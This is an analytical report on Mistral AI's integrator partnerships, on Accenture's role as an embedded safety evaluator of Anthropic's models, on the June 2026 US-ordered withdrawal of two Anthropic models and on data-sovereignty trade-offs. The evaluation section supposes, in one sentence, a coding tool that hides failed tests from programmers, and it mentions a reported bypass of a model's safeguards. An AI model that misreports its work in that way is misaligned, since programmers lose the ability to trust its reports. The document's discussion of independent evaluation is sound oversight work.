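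A sceptic could conclude that Mistral is just one more AI supplier for Accenture. Signing requires little of Accenture, the announcement pleases investors and clients, and Accenture has no obligation to sell any Mistral licences. The lack of figures and of a named joint client so far fits this reading.

Clients arguably want a choice of models from an integrator. One bank may want the best available model and be happy to use it through an American cloud. Another may have to keep its loan files on its own machines, which rules out Claude and OpenAI's leading models because neither developer lets customers download them. Accenture has to serve both banks, and it needs Mistral for the second even if most clients resemble the first.

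The agreement makes Mistral available to Accenture's clients, which has some value for a company with about 1,000 employees, but it does not make Mistral the default choice. Mistral's best chance is with clients that insist on running a model themselves. Even there it competes with Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models that also has a partnership with Accenture.

To check whether Accenture is offering a real choice of models, a client can ask it to test at least two developers' models on the client's own files, say how many of its people have installed each one before, and disclose any fee or discount that depends on the choice. The choice is real if the consultant can show test results for Mistral and Claude side by side, but not if only a Claude team is available, however many partners Accenture has.

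### What Accenture has told investors

Accenture had a strong reason to advertise its AI partnerships in 2026. Investors feared that companies would use AI for work they had been paying consultants and outsourcing firms to do, and Accenture's share price fell by more than 30% in the first nine months of the year. It then rose by as much as 24% during trading on 1 October, when the company published its annual results. *AI“砸饭碗”担忧暂缓！* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, linked the rise to relief that demand for consulting had held up. Accenture's bookings for the year reached a record $84.5 billion.

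In March 2026, Accenture forecast that its work with newer AI and data partners would more than double. It expected total revenue to grow by only 3% to 5% that year, Bloomberg reported. Accenture therefore expected this work to grow many times faster than the rest of the company, but it did not disclose how much revenue the work already brought in, so the forecast does not show how much the growth would add to total revenue.

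Accenture's later results make a rough upper limit possible. Its revenue grew by 6% in fiscal 2026, to $74.2 billion, which is an increase of about $4.2 billion. Revenue from the eight emerging partners, the group that includes Mistral, more than doubled. More than half of that revenue was therefore new. If the rest of the business did not shrink, the new part cannot have exceeded $4.2 billion, and so the whole cannot have exceeded:

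2 × $4.2 billion = $8.4 billion

That is about 11% of Accenture's revenue, shared among eight partners. The true figure could exceed this limit if revenue from other work fell, either because clients moved money from older projects to AI or because Accenture began to count existing projects under a new partner's name. It could also be far lower. But the calculation suggests that the whole group was a fairly small part of Accenture's business, and Mistral's part must have been smaller than that.

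Accenture has hardly mentioned Mistral in its statements to investors, apart from Sweet's list of partners in June. Being on that list means that Accenture counts Mistral among its eight most important newer partners, but not that Mistral brings in nearly as much work as OpenAI.

Accenture does not appear to have published a figure for its AI revenue in fiscal 2026. In its annual results, Accenture (2026) described growth by geographic market, industry and type of work. Sweet told investors that "AI is now embedded across all of our work", as Fairfield reported, and AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. If Accenture replaces a bank's payment system and adds an agent that answers customers' questions, any division of the fee between AI and everything else would be partly arbitrary. The lack of a figure also suits Accenture, which can present AI as a source of growth without anyone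 being able to check how much growth it has brought.

The revenue of the eight partners is the nearest substitute, but a poor one. Databricks and Snowflake, for example, sell systems for storing and analysing data, which clients were buying long before they used language models. The measure also leaves out AI work Accenture does with its older partners.

### Evaluating the models it sells

In September 2026 Accenture agreed to check the safety of Anthropic's models as well as sell them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and on 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

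The evaluators will red-team the models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and test the safeguards against misuse. They will also assess alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Outside testers usually see little beyond the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff directly.

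Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described the companies as each committing at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said only that both companies "expect to invest" that much in building capacity for AI model evaluation. That is about $200 million a year for Accenture, or 0.3% of its revenue. Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading.

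Accenture now uses Claude, sells it and judges its safety, and these roles can conflict. If Faculty discovered that Claude Code sometimes hides failed tests from the programmer, publishing this could cost Accenture sales, annoy an important partner and raise questions about software that Accenture's own developers had written with the tool. Even without falsifying a result, a team under such pressure might choose easier tests, describe a problem more mildly or wait a few months before reporting it.

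Anthropic also pays for the work directly. In the same announcement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). That is a reasonable answer to who should pay, but it does not address Accenture's income from selling Claude, which would continue even if a government paid for every evaluation.

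On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. The first condition in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they examine. The letter does not mention Accenture, but a business group, a three-year agreement and 30,000 people trained on Claude are surely significant commercial business, so on a plain reading Accenture does not meet the condition.

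Accenture may do better on the signatories' other criteria. They also wanted evaluators not to belong to an AI company and not to accept payment that depends on their findings, and there is no sign that Accenture breaks either rule. They also asked for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture could lose all its evaluation work for Anthropic with little effect on its accounts, whereas a small research group might have to close. But its sales of Claude are also at stake, so its size helps less than it first appears.

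The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the letter, is a group of twelve research organisations. Many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Bak-Coleman also described staff moving between these organisations and the industry. The head of Guidelight, one of the twelve, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

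This is a fair warning against treating the forum's members as neutral, but a former job at OpenAI creates a weaker conflict of interest than currently selling the product under examination. Donors who worry about AI may also push evaluators to find too much danger, while a seller has an interest in finding too little. A developer that wanted a balanced view could hire both kinds of evaluator, and the letter recommends using several organisations and publishing their disagreements. Anthropic called Accenture its first embedded evaluator, so others may follow.

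Amodei had said that the evaluators should be able to release their main findings "without editorial control". In private talks, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over publication to protect their trade secrets, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). A rule against publishing secrets could remove important findings, because the facts that reveal a model's risks can be ones that its developer wants to hide from competitors.

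One proposal in those talks was to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would be awkward for Accenture, which has agreements with most of the leading developers. Separating Faculty's evaluators from the rest of the company would help protect Anthropic's secrets, but an Accenture consultant could then recommend Claude to a bank while colleagues at Faculty knew of a serious weakness they were not free to mention.

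In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered all four credible but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Anthropic has promised broad access, but to a company that sells its products, so neither arrangement yet combines full access with an evaluator free of commercial ties.

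Anthropic's general answer to doubts about the scheme is that it remains responsible for its models' safety, and that evaluators make this responsibility easier to verify. It also acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. It explained Accenture's suitability by citing the company's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge is useful for spotting problems that appear only in everyday work, but Accenture gained it by selling and installing these systems. Neither company appears to have explained publicly how Faculty's findings will be kept separate from Accenture's interest in selling Claude.

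## Mistral's agreement with Tata Consultancy Services and its other routes to customers

Mistral works with integrators other than Accenture, which also sells other developers' models. On 28 May 2026, three months after the Accenture announcement, Mistral announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian technology services company with annual revenue of over $30 billion. TCS became the first global systems integrator for Mistral Forge, Mistral's product for training custom models.

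TCS will use Forge to build models for its clients, starting with banks, insurers, manufacturers, healthcare organisations and the public sector. It will also set up a Mistral centre where its staff will receive training, develop products for particular industries and support client projects. TCS will get early access to test versions of Mistral's models, so it can find problems, such as poor handling of insurance claims, before clients ask for the models.

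TCS did not disclose the value or length of the agreement, or how many people will work at the centre. The agreement is still a little more specific than Accenture's, because Accenture and Mistral announced neither a dedicated centre nor early access to models.

TCS is not the only integrator that can use Forge. Reply, an Italian consulting company, was already among Forge's early partners, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026), so TCS's claim to be first depends on the word "global". TCS is also not exclusive to Mistral, and two weeks later it announced a "Global Premier Partnership" with Anthropic.

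### What Forge does that Studio does not

*Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that clients can use Studio to build agents around an existing model and to restore an earlier version of an agent if a change causes a fault. Building or restoring an agent this way leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas Forge changes them and covers far more of the training process than ordinary fine-tuning.

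Suppose an insurer has thirty years of claims files full of its own abbreviations. Mistral AI's *Build AI models that know your enterprise* describes the stages that training a model on these files could follow. Forge can first generate artificial examples to fill gaps in the files, such as a type of fraud that appears only a few times a year. The insurer can then continue the model's pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and the software adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. Over millions of pages, the model learns the abbreviations and the usual course of a claim.

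The next stage trains the model to answer in the way the insurer wants, and Forge offers several methods for it:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of correct answers.
- Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, and makes the preferred kind more likely.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt a task, scores the result and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score could be how often the model agrees with the insurer's senior claims handlers.

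The insurer then tests the model on its own measures of success.

Forge also supports a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of extra ones. A model's parameters sit in large tables. Retraining a table of 4,096 by 4,096 means adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation instead trains two narrow tables and adds their product to the original. If they are 16 numbers wide, they contain:

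2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers

That is less than 1% as many, so the training needs much less memory.

Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, argued that supervised fine-tuning is enough for a proof of concept but that the hardest problems need the other methods too. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* reported several of her examples. Mistral adapted its coding model for the telecoms company Ericsson, which has code in an internal language that no general model had been trained on. It also helped a hedge fund write its own tests and then trained a model to do better on them. Salamanca gave no measured results for either project. Higher scores on the hedge fund's tests would also be weak evidence of improvement unless some of the tests were kept out of the training.

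Salamanca conceded that existing models "can get you very far". Most of the office work that HSBC listed probably needs no custom model. Forge is more useful to a company with a lot of unusual data and a problem valuable enough to justify the expense. Mistral charges a licence fee for Forge, with optional fees for preparing data and for scientists who work with the client's team. If the client trains on its own machines, Mistral does not charge for computing and, according to Salamanca, sees none of the data. At launch, Forge worked only with Mistral's own models, though Mistral planned to add others.

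Accenture and Mistral named Studio but not Forge in their February announcement. Mistral did not announce Forge until 17 March, 150sec reported, so the omission is not evidence that Accenture cannot use it. But Accenture does not appear to have announced a role with Forge since then, so a client that wants a custom model should ask who would train it and whether they have done so before.

### Capgemini, cloud companies and direct sales

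Mistral has worked with Capgemini for much longer than with Accenture or TCS. Mistral and Capgemini signed an agreement in February 2024, when Mistral was less than a year old. Mensch said then that deployment at scale was "one of the biggest barriers" to the spread of generative AI, according to Capgemini (2024).

In May 2025 Capgemini and Mistral extended their partnership to SAP, the German software company. Capgemini offered a library of more than 50 ready-made uses of AI that draw on Mistral's models, such as inspecting energy equipment with drones and choosing products to purchase. This was fifteen months after their first agreement. If Accenture and Mistral work at the same pace, their first joint products will appear around May 2027, so the lack of any so far is not a bad sign.

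A list of uses does not prove that clients bought them. Capgemini (2025) described only one client project in detail, an assistant for suppliers to the car parts maker Brose. That project used SAP's AI services, and Capgemini did not connect it with Mistral. The best evidence from this partnership is still the coding assistant that Capgemini's own programmers use.

Capgemini is also a significant customer. In August 2026 it joined ASML, CMA CGM and two other organisations in committing to buy computing capacity that Mistral will build later. The commitments last about five years and allow no early exit, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. Mistral has not published the amounts, but Capgemini's commitment is firmer than any Accenture has announced.

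Mistral also sells through cloud companies. Mistral AI's *Partnering with Mistral* lists Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud among its partners. A company that already rents computing from one of them can use a Mistral model through its existing account, which saves Mistral much of the work of finding and signing the customer. The cloud company presumably keeps part of the price, and it also offers competing models. An integrator can still be involved. Capgemini, for example, installs Mistral's models on Microsoft's cloud and on clients' own machines.

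Mistral won many of its best-known customers directly, including HSBC, ASML and CMA CGM. France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement in January 2026 to run Mistral's technology on national infrastructure (TIME, 2026). The bank BNP Paribas became Mistral's first customer in 2023, when Mistral had about 15 employees. BNP Paribas uses AI agents to check the documents it must collect about its clients. A bank representative said that the share of incomplete files had fallen from 80% to 10% and that processing now took days instead of weeks. The bank's platform for language models has 65,000 users.

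These results suggest that Mistral can support a large installation without a partner, since VentureBeat mentioned no integrator in its report on the project. But the results come from a video shown at Mistral's own conference, and BNP Paribas is an investor in Mistral.

Mistral is still hiring its own salespeople, so integrators add to its direct sales rather than replace them. a16z's *Careers at Mistral AI* listed 190 open jobs in September 2026, including one selling to public sector clients in the United Arab Emirates.

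### Mistral's implementation team

Mistral employs its own staff in four roles to install its technology at clients. The table compares their work, as Mistral describes it, with the services Accenture sells.

| Role at Mistral | Work | Overlap with Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment strategists | Lead a project from start to finish | Large: consulting and project management |
| Applied AI engineers | Build complete applications | Large: connecting models to a client's systems and building agents |
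| Applied AI scientists | Handle the most advanced uses | Smaller: few consultants have trained a large model |
| Deployment engineers | Keep the system available, secure and able to grow | Large: installation and managed services |

The strategists' work is particularly close to consulting. Inference Jobs' *AI Deployment Strategist, AI4Engineering* advertises one of these posts at Mistral. The strategist will run workshops for a client's engineers, deal with its security team and travel for 30% to 60% of the time, and the advertisement gives data science consulting as an example of suitable experience. Mistral also has its own version of the training it promised to provide with Accenture. According to Mistral AI's *Custom model training*, the company has set up more than ten AI labs jointly with clients to make those clients more independent.

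Accenture therefore has good reason to see Mistral as a competitor. If it introduces Mistral to a car maker and the first project goes well, the car maker could give the next one directly to Mistral's engineers, who know the models better, instead of Accenture. A consultant who worries about this may prefer to recommend a developer less interested in installing its models itself, or may keep Mistral's staff away from the client.

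But Mistral has too few people to take much of Accenture's work. Its roughly 1,000 employees include researchers, salespeople and data centre staff, and it has not said how many work on implementation. If Accenture trained 1% of its 784,000 employees to install Mistral's products, it would have 7,840 installers, nearly eight times Mistral's staff.

Mistral's customers also need a lot of installation work. According to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), most of them run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. Each of these has different hardware, security rules and databases. TechBriefly's *Mistral AI lands major Accenture deal for custom business solutions* (2026) pointed out that consulting firms have integration skills that AI developers often lack. Accenture's engineers are more likely than Mistral's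 to know a bank's twenty-year-old loan database, for example.

Mistral's revenue target is another reason to leave most of this work to partners. Revenue of €1 billion from 1,000 employees would be €1 million (about $1.17 million) per employee, compared with about $95,000 at Accenture. Mistral could not come close to that by selling labour at rates similar to Accenture's, so it has to sell mostly software, access to models and computing capacity. Its engineers are more valuable to the company when they win a large customer or solve a problem that future customers share.

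The need for partners therefore looks stronger than the rivalry. Palantir, which is known for sending its own engineers to clients, is also one of Accenture's eight emerging partners, so such overlap does not rule out a working relationship. Mistral's staff will most likely serve the largest and most technically demanding clients, while integrators serve the rest. Accenture would get more of the work but less of the most interesting work. The TCS agreement suggests that Mistral may hand over some of that too, since it includes training custom models, the work closest to Mistral's own expertise.

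### Revenue, customers and funding

Most of Mistral's growth up to early 2026 came before Accenture could have affected it. Mistral reported €300 million in annual recurring revenue in September 2025, according to Maddyness. In February 2026, the month of the Accenture announcement, The Decoder put its annualised revenue at over $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. About 60% of revenue came from Europe. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue times twelve, so in a fast-growing company it is much higher than the past year's revenue. Mistral's actual revenue in 2025 was $200 million, according to daily.dev's *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire*, a summary of a Forbes article.

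The target for the end of 2026 is about one billion, but reports differ on what that means. The Decoder described it as $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, and VentureBeat as €1 billion in revenue for 2026. These are very different goals. In April, Mistral forecast that its monthly revenue would reach $80 million by the end of the year, as Deutscher reported. Multiplied by twelve, this is $960 million, close to The Decoder's version. But if monthly revenue rose steadily from about $33 million at the start of the year to $80 million at the end, the total for 2026 would be:

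12 × ($33 million + $80 million) ÷ 2 = $678 million

That is well short of €1 billion, so the target is more plausible as a rate for Mistral to reach by December than as its revenue for the whole year.

On 8 September 2026, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. It called this the largest equity round by a European technology company. Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) noted that the valuation had nearly doubled, but the new figure includes the €3 billion raised. Without it, investors valued the company at about €18 billion, roughly 54% more than the €11.7 billion of a year earlier.

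Mistral said at the same time that it operated in 20 countries and had more than 125 large customers, up from the more than 100 that The Decoder reported in February. Accenture may have helped win some of the new customers, but neither company has said so. Mistral did not credit any of its growth to integrators in the funding announcement, and Maddyness's January list of Mistral's revenue sources did not include resale by integrators.

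Accenture's own use of Mistral's products must bring in some revenue, but probably not much. Mistral's assistant, Vibe, costs $24.99 per user per month on its plan for teams. If Accenture bought it for 30,000 people, as many as it planned to train on Claude, it would pay about $9 million a year at list price, or roughly 2% of Mistral's annualised revenue in February. Accenture would probably negotiate a discount. To make much difference to Mistral's revenue, Accenture would have to sell Mistral's products to its clients, and neither company has published figures for such sales.

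## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, and how much control a Mistral client has

Mistral's main argument against its larger competitors is that customers can keep running its models whatever a foreign government decides. Accenture and Mistral used the same argument in February when they promised clients "strategic autonomy". In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, so European companies could judge that promise against a real interruption.

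### How customers lost two models overnight

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it removed both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Its other models stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

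The letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had found only minor, known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

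On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban had meanwhile shut out people defending computer networks in allied countries.

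The practical damage in Europe was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), so few companies can have built anything important on it, and those that had could go back to an older Claude model. But companies would have had no more notice if they had been building on Fable for a year.

### Whether the order was legal

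American companies need a licence to send certain goods and technologies abroad. The Commerce Department can add a licence requirement at once, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters before, for example to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security, an online law journal, considered the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

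According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence work by users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. The second is an odd basis for a ban that also covered civilian users such as loan officers in Paris, and Commerce did not explain in its letter what military intelligence use it had in mind.

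The main legal dispute is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives an answer, not the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

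The government's best reply is probably that a competitor can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review found the reply weak, because the rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to something like its original code.

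Rozenshtein was somewhat more sympathetic to the government. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could itself count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot catch them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

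A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. Even a strong lawsuit would have been little help to a European customer, because the models became unavailable within hours and a court case usually takes months.

Another withdrawal could happen. An executive order in June created a framework for giving the government early access to new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still had not published the framework by October, leaving it unclear which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the June ban had turned this supposedly voluntary framework into a licensing system in practice. If so, a European company that buys an American model depends on the US government's approval as well as the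 developer's.

### How Europe reacted

European politicians treated the withdrawal as a warning. The European Commission said it showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, and that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said his country urgently had to catch up in AI, according to the broadcaster DW. In France, the conservative Bruno Retailleau warned that others could unplug a dependent nation overnight, and the left-wing Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, included their remarks but rejected the idea of a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. It described a security problem that needed better governance, though it criticised the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed.

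The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026) reported that Austria had urged the EU to consider hosting Anthropic. New servers in Vienna would not have solved the problem, because the Commerce Department's licence requirement also covered transfers of the models between foreign countries. The French AI and Digital Council argued that hosting in France would not stop Washington from switching off an American service, though it might help in negotiations.

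Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. A contract alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey its government whatever it had promised its customers. Trade threats might have helped, but The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* reported that EU leaders had no plans to confront President Trump over the order at that week's G7 summit.

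Businesses were less alarmed than politicians. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* described companies that feared buying local would make them less efficient. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty.

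Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. He saw no ready alternative to the American models, although Accenture had signed with Mistral less than four months earlier. He recommended reducing the most critical dependencies while alternatives mature, and treating sovereignty as a matter of degree.

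### Mistral's four tests

Mistral AI defines sovereignty as keeping control of four things, which can serve as tests of any installation. For a bank with an assistant that checks loan applications, they would mean the following:

- **Data:** the loan files stay inside the bank's own boundaries.
- **Models:** the bank can control the model and adapt it.
- **Computing:** the processors are private, and the bank can predict their availability and cost.
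- **Systems in production:** the bank can control the finished assistant and audit what it does.

These tests are sensible, but none of them concerns governments. A German bank could pass all four with a Chinese or American open-weight model on its own servers. A client worried about a repeat of the June withdrawal also needs to know who could stop its system and whom a court could order to hand over its data. European discussion of court-ordered disclosure usually centres on one American law.

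### The CLOUD Act and whom it reaches

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute over a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won in an appeals court in 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

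The Act covers companies that provide electronic communications, or that store and process data for the public. When they receive a valid order, they must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored in the United States or abroad. American investigators still need the usual legal authority, which for the content of messages generally means a warrant from a judge.

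The Act covers companies within the reach of American courts, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. The customer's nationality does not protect its data. EU data protection law restricts transfers based solely on a foreign court's order, so a provider can face conflicting legal duties. Encryption helps if only the client holds the key, but it helps less with AI than with storage, because a model normally has to process the text in readable form.

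Accenture is incorporated in Ireland, but the Act still applies to it because it has large American subsidiaries that are clearly subject to American courts. Its New York stock listing matters less, since that subjects Accenture to American securities law but would probably not by itself entitle a court to a French client's loan files.

The harder issue is whether Accenture controls those files. If it keeps them in its own cloud account, or its engineers hold the administrator passwords, a prosecutor could argue that it does. If its French subsidiary holds the files, the argument might depend on whether the American subsidiaries have a right to obtain them or can reach them through shared systems. If engineers only log in to the bank's servers under supervision, Accenture has a much better case for refusing. It could also argue that such work is not the kind of service to the public that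 the Act covers, although prosecutors can use ordinary subpoenas to demand records from companies outside the Act.

### Four ways to run the same model

The table compares four arrangements for a European client. In the last one, Accenture runs a Mistral model on the client's own machines.

| Arrangement | Who could stop it | Whom a court could order to hand over data |
|---|---|---|
| Client's own machines | The client. Mistral could refuse new versions or end a commercial licence | The client |
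| Mistral's cloud | Mistral, or French or EU authorities through it | Mistral, most easily through European courts |
| Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft, or the US government through it. Mistral could withdraw the model from sale | Microsoft, through American or European courts |
| Operated by Accenture | Accenture could stop its work, but the client could keep the model running | The client, and Accenture for any data it controls |

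#### On the client's own machines

A model on the client's own machines does best on all four tests. The data stays in the building, the client can retrain the model, and nobody else uses the processors. Khawam (2026) observed in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters. An order like the one in June could stop Mistral from publishing its next model, but it could not erase a copy in a bank's data centre.

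The licence can still limit this control. A large company may have to stop using Medium 3.5 when its contract ends, even though the files would still work. Hosting a model also does not protect a client from orders addressed to it. HSBC does business in the United States, so American authorities can demand records from it directly.

#### On Mistral's cloud

On Mistral's cloud, the loan files leave the bank, so the arrangement fails the data test on a strict reading. The bank also depends on Mistral to keep offering the model version the bank has tested. Reserved capacity does better on the computing test because the bank does not share processors with other customers, but Mistral still manages them.

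The US government has much less power over this arrangement than over Anthropic, because both Mistral and the servers are in the EU. It still has some, because Mistral has offices and customers in the United States and an American court might claim authority over it. A London bank that moves from Anthropic to Mistral's cloud would depend on the French government instead of the American one. The French government may be more predictable, but that is a political judgement.

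#### On Microsoft's cloud

A client that uses a Mistral model on Microsoft's cloud can choose a European data centre and adapt the model, but Microsoft, an American company, runs the infrastructure and is subject to the CLOUD Act. In June 2025 Microsoft France's director of legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry that the company could not guarantee it would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval, but said that this had not happened.

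The US government could also target the client instead of the model. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025, the French AI and Digital Council noted. If a sanctioned client used Mistral's models through Microsoft, Mistral's nationality would not protect it. Few companies need to worry about being sanctioned themselves, but an international court or a state-owned arms maker might.

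Microsoft also sells Azure Local, software for running parts of its cloud on the client's own machines. This keeps data on site, and some versions work without an outside connection. A client that chooses it should find out how long the system would keep running if Microsoft stopped providing updates or renewing the licence.

#### Operated by Accenture

When Accenture runs the model on the client's machines, the client can do as well on the data, model and computing tests as if it ran the model alone. The test of systems in production is harder to pass. If only Accenture's engineers know how to restart the loan assistant or change its instructions, the bank doesn't control it in practice. If Accenture hosts everything in its own account with an American cloud company, the bank has the same weaknesses as in the Microsoft arrangement, and one more company can see its data.

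Accenture may depend on American models for its work on Mistral systems. Tens of thousands of its developers were to receive Claude Code, so a wider ban than the one in June could slow repairs to a client's system even if it kept running. A client can reduce these risks by keeping the administrator passwords, storing a copy of the model and its settings, and having its own staff restart the system once a year without Accenture's help.

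### Mistral's own dependence on American companies

Mistral trains and runs its models mainly on processors from the American company Nvidia. The US government has shown that it is willing to limit sales of such chips even to allies. A rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration would have capped sales to many countries, including Poland and Austria but not France. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. If a new rule limited sales to Mistral, the company could keep using the processors it owns, but it could not easily replace them or add more, and its future models would fall further behind.

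Many of Mistral's investors are also American. PSG Equity, a Boston investment firm, helped lead the September 2026 round, and Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures, the venture capital firms a16z and General Catalyst, and funds managed by BlackRock took part. Minority shareholders cannot usually order a company to hand over customers' data or shut down a service, so dependence on these investors matters less than dependence on the chips. Large investors may influence other decisions, such as whether Mistral keeps publishing its best models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing theirs, and that Europe needs several developers of its own.

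Mistral's closest new tie is with Microsoft. In July 2026 the two companies announced that Microsoft would use Mistral's processors in Europe to meet demand for Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft committed several billion dollars to help Mistral expand this computing capacity, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft et Mistral renforcent leur partenariat dans l'IA*. Microsoft also added Medium 3.5 and Mistral's document-reading model, OCR 4, to its platforms for building AI applications, and let customers run Mistral's open models on Azure Local.

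The companies did not give an exact amount. Even $2 billion over five years would be $400 million a year, about as much as Mistral's annualised revenue in February. Microsoft could become one of Mistral's largest sources of income, which would make it hard for Mistral to refuse Microsoft anything important. The French AI and Digital Council had warned a month earlier that new data centres in France would do little for sovereignty if most of their capacity went to American technology companies.

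There is a reasonable case for the agreement. Mistral owns the processors and Microsoft is its customer, so the US government cannot shut them down by ordering Microsoft to do so. The money also lets Mistral build capacity it could not otherwise afford. If Microsoft left, Mistral would have a financial problem, but its clients' models would still run. The share of the new capacity that Mistral keeps for European customers will show whether the agreement makes them more independent.

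Mistral responds to worries about control by saying that it builds everything a customer needs to avoid depending on a single supplier, including models, data centres and finished products. It also presents its mix of European, Asian and American investors as an endorsement of its approach. Neither claim addresses its most serious dependence, which is on chips. Mistral could more fairly say that its American suppliers can slow it down but cannot take back the open-weight models its clients already have. This is an advantage over Anthropic, but only for clients that have downloaded a model and have the machines to run it.

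### What clients give up in capability

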